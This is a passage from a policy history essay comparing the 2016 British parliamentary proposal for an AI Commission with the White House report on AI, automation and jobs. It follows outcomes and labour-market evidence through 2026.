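The committee's most distinctive proposal was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science. The Commission would study the social, ethical and legal effects of "recent and potential developments" in AI, set principles for developing and using it, and advise the government on regulation. Its members would include lawyers, philosophers and social scientists as well as engineers, with seats for industry, campaign groups and the public. It would also run a wide programme of public discussion.

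Part of the idea came from researchers worried about human extinction. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Global Priorities Project sent the committee joint evidence supporting a "Warnock-Style" Commission. The philosopher Mary Warnock had led an inquiry into the ethics of in vitro fertilisation in the early 1980s, when the technique was new, and a regulator for fertility treatment followed. The proposal was consistent with the Future of Humanity Institute's opposition to early regulation, since a commission can work out principles years before anyone needs a law.

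People without those fears liked the model too. The computer scientist Nick Jennings, who spoke for a Royal Society working group, praised it in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), but said general AI was "an extremely long way away". He contrasted the model with the handling of genetically modified crops, where he thought the public had been brought in too late. Geoff Mulgan, who ran the innovation foundation Nesta, had proposed a Machine Intelligence Commission in a talk at the Turing Institute in February 2016. He wanted new institutions that could "interrogate, inspect and influence" the technology. The committee cited his plan and the joint evidence in the same paragraph, but the Commission it proposed would have had no power to inspect. The committee justified the Commission on the grounds of bias, privacy, safety and similar issues, and did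 not mention extinction in its conclusions.

Cath and colleagues called the Commission "an excellent suggestion", but all five belonged to the Turing Institute, which would have housed it. Their article lists the affiliation on its first page, and a footnote to the quoted remark begins a disclosure but breaks off mid-sentence. The affiliation is a reason to discount their enthusiasm for the Commission. It matters less for the rest of the comparison, in which they often criticized the British report and praised the American one for its research plan.

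On 21 October the institute wrote to the committee to welcome the report and, according to Tech Monitor, offered to take a leading role. The Royal Society (2016) responded on the day the report appeared by pointing to a review of data governance that it was already conducting with the British Academy. On 30 November the prime minister, Theresa May, mentioned the committee's call for a government strategy in a letter to her science advisers (10 Downing Street, 2016).

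The government replied to the committee on 16 January 2017, 96 days after the committee's report was published, although Cath and colleagues gave the usual limit as 60. The Royal Society (2017) welcomed the government's "signal that it will draw on expertise" to establish principles and regulation for AI. As the Royal Society described it, the government had promised to listen to experts, which is as vague as anything in the October report. Cath and colleagues submitted their article four days after the reply, but they had decided to compare only the first reports, so their readers could not see how little the committee's clearest proposal had achieved by then.

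The government never set up the Commission in the form the committee wanted, and instead announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in its November 2017 budget. The Nuffield Foundation's *Response to the 2017 budget announcement* (2017) traced this partly to the review by the Royal Society and the British Academy, so the committee can claim only some of the credit. May gave more details in January 2018, according to Davis's *The importance of governance in today's data driven world* (2018). The centre was to cost £9 million. A review commissioned by the UK Government also proposed that the Turing Institute become the national institute for AI as well as data science.

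According to WiredGov's *Government's response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018), by June 2018 the government was relying on three new bodies: the centre, an Office for Artificial Intelligence and an AI Council. The AI Council was the closest equivalent to the robotics leadership council that ministers had promised in March 2015. In a November 2018 debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018), a minister said that the government had announced the AI Council's chair but had not yet set up the council.

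## The December report on jobs and the next administration's response

*Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, the December 2016 report from the Executive Office of the President, put the share of jobs under threat over the next decade or two at 9 to 47 percent. The range is wide because the two studies behind it used different methods. For the higher figure, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University asked AI experts which occupations foreseeable technology could feasibly take over, then worked out how many Americans had such jobs. Three researchers writing for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, objected that machines take over tasks, and that most jobs combine several. They expected many jobs to change but only 9 percent to be at risk of disappearing completely.

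In their own study of driving jobs, White House economists estimated that self-driving vehicles threatened 80 to 100 percent of jobs driving heavy trucks but 30 to 40 percent of school bus jobs, because school bus drivers also look after children and a self-driving bus would still need an adult on board. They multiplied such percentages by the number of workers in each of six occupations and estimated that AI might eliminate or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million of the 3.7 million jobs. More than half of the threatened jobs were in heavy trucks. The total does not subtract any new jobs, and the economists warned that the changes could take decades.

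Frey and Osborne and the OECD researchers estimated what technology could do and did not forecast unemployment. The December report also pointed out that shrinking and closing businesses already destroy about 6 percent of jobs every three months, while other businesses create slightly more. Even a loss of 47 percent, spread evenly over ten years, would come to about 1.2 percent a quarter, a fifth of the usual rate. Losses from automation could be harder to absorb, however, because a cashier whose shop closes can apply to another shop only if the other shops have not all installed machines. The report acknowledged that the economy's ability to cope would depend on how quickly jobs were lost and how concentrated the losses were in particular occupations.

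A month earlier, Bundy had warned that AI disrupts society much faster than society adjusts. He expected job losses to outnumber new jobs at first, so there might be a period of mass unemployment even if the long-run effect was harmless. He gave no figures, but the December report contains some evidence for slow adjustment. Workers who lost their jobs in recent decades, for example because a plant closed, were still earning at least 10 percent less ten or more years later.

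### The forecast about low-paid work

"Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy" predicted who would lose work with more confidence than how many people would. Using Frey and Osborne's results, it said that automation would put pressure on 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour, 31 percent of those paying $20 to $40, and 4 percent of those paying more. The OECD study found a similar pattern for education, with 44 percent of American workers who had not finished high school holding highly automatable jobs, compared with 1 percent of those with at least a bachelor's degree.

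The text presents the wage figures as shares of jobs, but the axis of the accompanying chart labels them as the median probability of automation. These are different quantities, because a group of jobs with a median risk of 31 percent might contain very few high-risk jobs or many. Low-paid work is the most exposed on either reading.

The December report judged well-paid work to be safer because AI could not yet replicate creativity, judgement or social intelligence. It also considered that such work might be at risk, because high salaries give companies a reason to build tools that let lower-paid staff do an expert's job. Tax software had already done this to some accountants. In a box headed "The End of Work?", the report noted that machines were getting better at translation and basic writing and might one day replace much human labour, but it called this speculative. Bundy had also warned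 about professional jobs, citing *The Future of the Professions*, a 2015 book by Richard and Daniel Susskind.

### Three strategies and the case against a basic income

*Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* recommended three strategies. The first was to invest in AI, since Jason Furman, the president's chief economist, worried most that the country had too little of it. This meant funding research, using AI to defend computer networks, recruiting a more diverse workforce and protecting competition. The second was education and training, from preschool to two free years of community college. The third was to help workers through the transition with better unemployment insurance, a higher minimum wage, stronger unions and higher taxes on capital.

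Some of the December recommendations included figures, unlike those from October. *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* calculated that raising federal spending on job training from $3 billion to $18 billion, the same share of the economy as in Germany, would pay for retraining another 2.5 million people a year at $6,000 each. That would be enough to retrain all the threatened drivers in roughly a year. The largest federal programme was training about 175,000 people a year. The report also supported wage insurance, which would replace up to half of the pay people lost when they had to take a worse-paid job.

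Feldman (2017), in *White House Frames AI Policy*, thought the training proposals made sense, given how haphazardly businesses train people, but he saw little need for the government to fund AI research.

Cath and colleagues were convinced that the government had an important role, but objected that many of the report's proposals were, in its own words, "important regardless of AI-driven automation". They wanted policies on education and the safety net that dealt more directly with AI. The rest of the sentence they quoted says that all the proposals would matter more if AI changed the economy a great deal. The report had also explained that a broad response was preferable because nobody could predict where AI would have most effect, or easily separate its effects from those of globalisation and weaker unions. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016),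 a short online summary with the same title as the report, gives the same explanation but leaves out the 9 to 47 percent range.

"Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy" makes a good case for training and unemployment insurance, which help people who have lost their jobs for any reason. Its case for a higher minimum wage is weaker. The report's account of economic history says that companies tend to develop machines that replace expensive workers. A higher minimum wage would make low-paid workers more expensive, and the report identifies them as the people most at risk from automation. It does not discuss this conflict.

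Some people wanted a more radical remedy, a universal basic income, paid regularly in cash to everyone without conditions. Its supporters included Charles Murray on the right, the former union leader Andy Stern on the left, and technologists such as Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The December report includes Furman's reply that many people would lack the right skills or fail to find the new jobs, but that automation would not make most people unemployable. He therefore argued that the government should help them into work instead of adopting a policy "premised on giving up".

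Furman was arguing against plans to replace existing benefits, such as food aid and Medicaid, with cash. His argument is weaker against a basic income paid on top of those benefits, and it would fail if AI left most people without work. Feldman noted that Obama himself seemed at least open to the idea. For the worst case, the December report suggested that policymakers might explore "countervailing job creation strategies", but did not describe any.

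Gene Sperling, who advised Obama on economic policy, has since filled part of this gap. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that he thinks the government should aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments to make up for lost jobs. He wants to use revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He argues that workers can demand better pay and conditions when employers have to compete for them.

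### The Trump administration

Feldman predicted that most of the recommendations would "fall by the wayside" under Donald Trump and a Republican Congress. On 24 March 2017 the new Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, told Mike Allen of the news site Axios that the loss of American jobs to AI was "not even on my radar screen". When Allen asked whether it was seven years away, Mnuchin said he thought it was "50 or 100 more years" (Boyle 2017, *Treasury chief downplays AI impact on jobs*). He also said he was optimistic about robots (Axios 2017, *Mnuchin*).

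Mnuchin's view outraged many people. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, compared it to climate change denial, Fortune (2017) reported. Scripps News' *Steven Mnuchin not worried about automation displacing jobs* contrasted his remarks with the Obama administration's finding that low-wage jobs were easier to automate. It also cited an estimate by the consultancy PwC, published the same day, that 38 percent of US jobs could be at high risk by the early 2030s.

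The American Institute for Economic Research partly defended Mnuchin, pointing out that Allen had asked specifically about AI and that Mnuchin had talked elsewhere in the discussion about automation replacing low-paid jobs. Mnuchin did not count self-driving cars as AI because they used "real technology we have today", according to Engadget's *Treasury secretary doesn't see AI as a threat to jobs* (2017). He therefore seems to have meant something closer to general AI, which the Obama White House also thought was decades away. That makes his forecast less eccentric, but truck drivers can lose their jobs to self-driving trucks whether or not those trucks count as AI.

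The Trump administration published its update of the research plan in June 2019. The update kept all seven priorities and added an eighth, partnerships between the government and organisations such as companies and universities. In 2023 the Biden administration added a ninth, international collaboration. Federal AI research, which Feldman had thought the least necessary part of the programme, therefore continued under both parties.

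### Who has lost work by 2026

Office jobs are in short supply in 2026. Irwin and Brown reported on a November study by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The researchers found that the United States had about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the 2005–19 growth trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. Companies had mostly stopped hiring rather than laid people off. In 2016 the White House had expected "little decline in demand for higher-skilled workers".

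The size of the gap depends heavily on the method. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, had earlier estimated it at about 3 million. He used the trend from 2015 to 2019, when employment in finance, information and business services grew by a steady 1.9 percent a year. He also seems to have counted a slightly larger group of jobs, because his figures imply a trend of about 37 million, compared with 33.4 million in the November study.

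Levanon thought AI was a likely cause, though not necessarily the only one. The gap was widening in very different industries, whereas the effects of a temporary shock should fade. Technology companies' overhiring during the pandemic could not explain most of the gap, since the information sector accounted for less than a tenth of the missing jobs. Output had also kept growing without the extra workers.

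The timing is a problem for this explanation, because white-collar employment was already falling in the spring of 2023, only a few months after ChatGPT's release. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) noted that the decline started long before AI threatened more widespread job losses. The November study's researchers also mentioned higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. AI may have prolonged a slump that began for other reasons, but nobody has shown how many of the 1.5 million missing jobs are due to AI.

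Studies that compare similar workers provide better evidence. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers had held steady. They controlled for shocks to individual companies, so trouble at a few large employers can't explain the result. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI does the work itself instead of helping people do it.

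*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that employment had fallen by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent among new graduates with the most exposed degrees, partly because more of them were taking jobs in lower-paying sectors. Workers like these had looked almost completely safe in the 2016 figures.

Studies of the whole economy show much smaller effects. In June 2026, Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in US employment, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). An International Labour Organization review the same month found that large-scale displacement was still limited. Bundy's warning about professional work now looks more accurate than his warning about mass unemployment.

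The 2016 forecast about low pay may still prove partly right. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations before and after 2023, drawing on records of how people used Anthropic's Claude. It found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 6.7 percent. The fall was 10.7 percent in the lowest-paid quarter, while top earners saw no significant change. If this is right, AI is slowing low-paid workers' wage growth rather than eliminating their jobs.

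Forecasters still disagree about which jobs will be affected. Indeed's Hiring Lab expects AI to affect high-wage office work almost exclusively. In *Workforce in motion*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect more than 70 percent of declining employment to be in the lowest-paid two-fifths of jobs, mainly in office support, retail and transport. Their forecast also covers other kinds of automation, which may explain some of the difference.

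Call centre jobs fit the 2016 forecast better than most office work because they are routine and often open to people without much experience. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that global call centre employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak and has fallen year over year for eight straight quarters. The best evidence that AI is responsible comes from middle-income countries, where call centre employment grew in line with other office work before ChatGPT but has since stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing.

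The Philippines seems to be an exception. Its contact centres and related businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, The Straits Times reported. In *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, Rogelberg quotes Torsten Slok, who co-wrote the study of wages, as saying that AI is "fueling" the industry's expansion. Jobs could fall globally but rise in the Philippines if companies are moving the remaining work to cheaper countries. In that case, the loss of a call centre job in a rich country could be due to AI, offshoring or both.

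Revelio Labs found that people who leave call centres in middle-income countries have difficulty moving up. Only 10.8 percent of those who change occupation reach technical support, customer success, software or data jobs, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.
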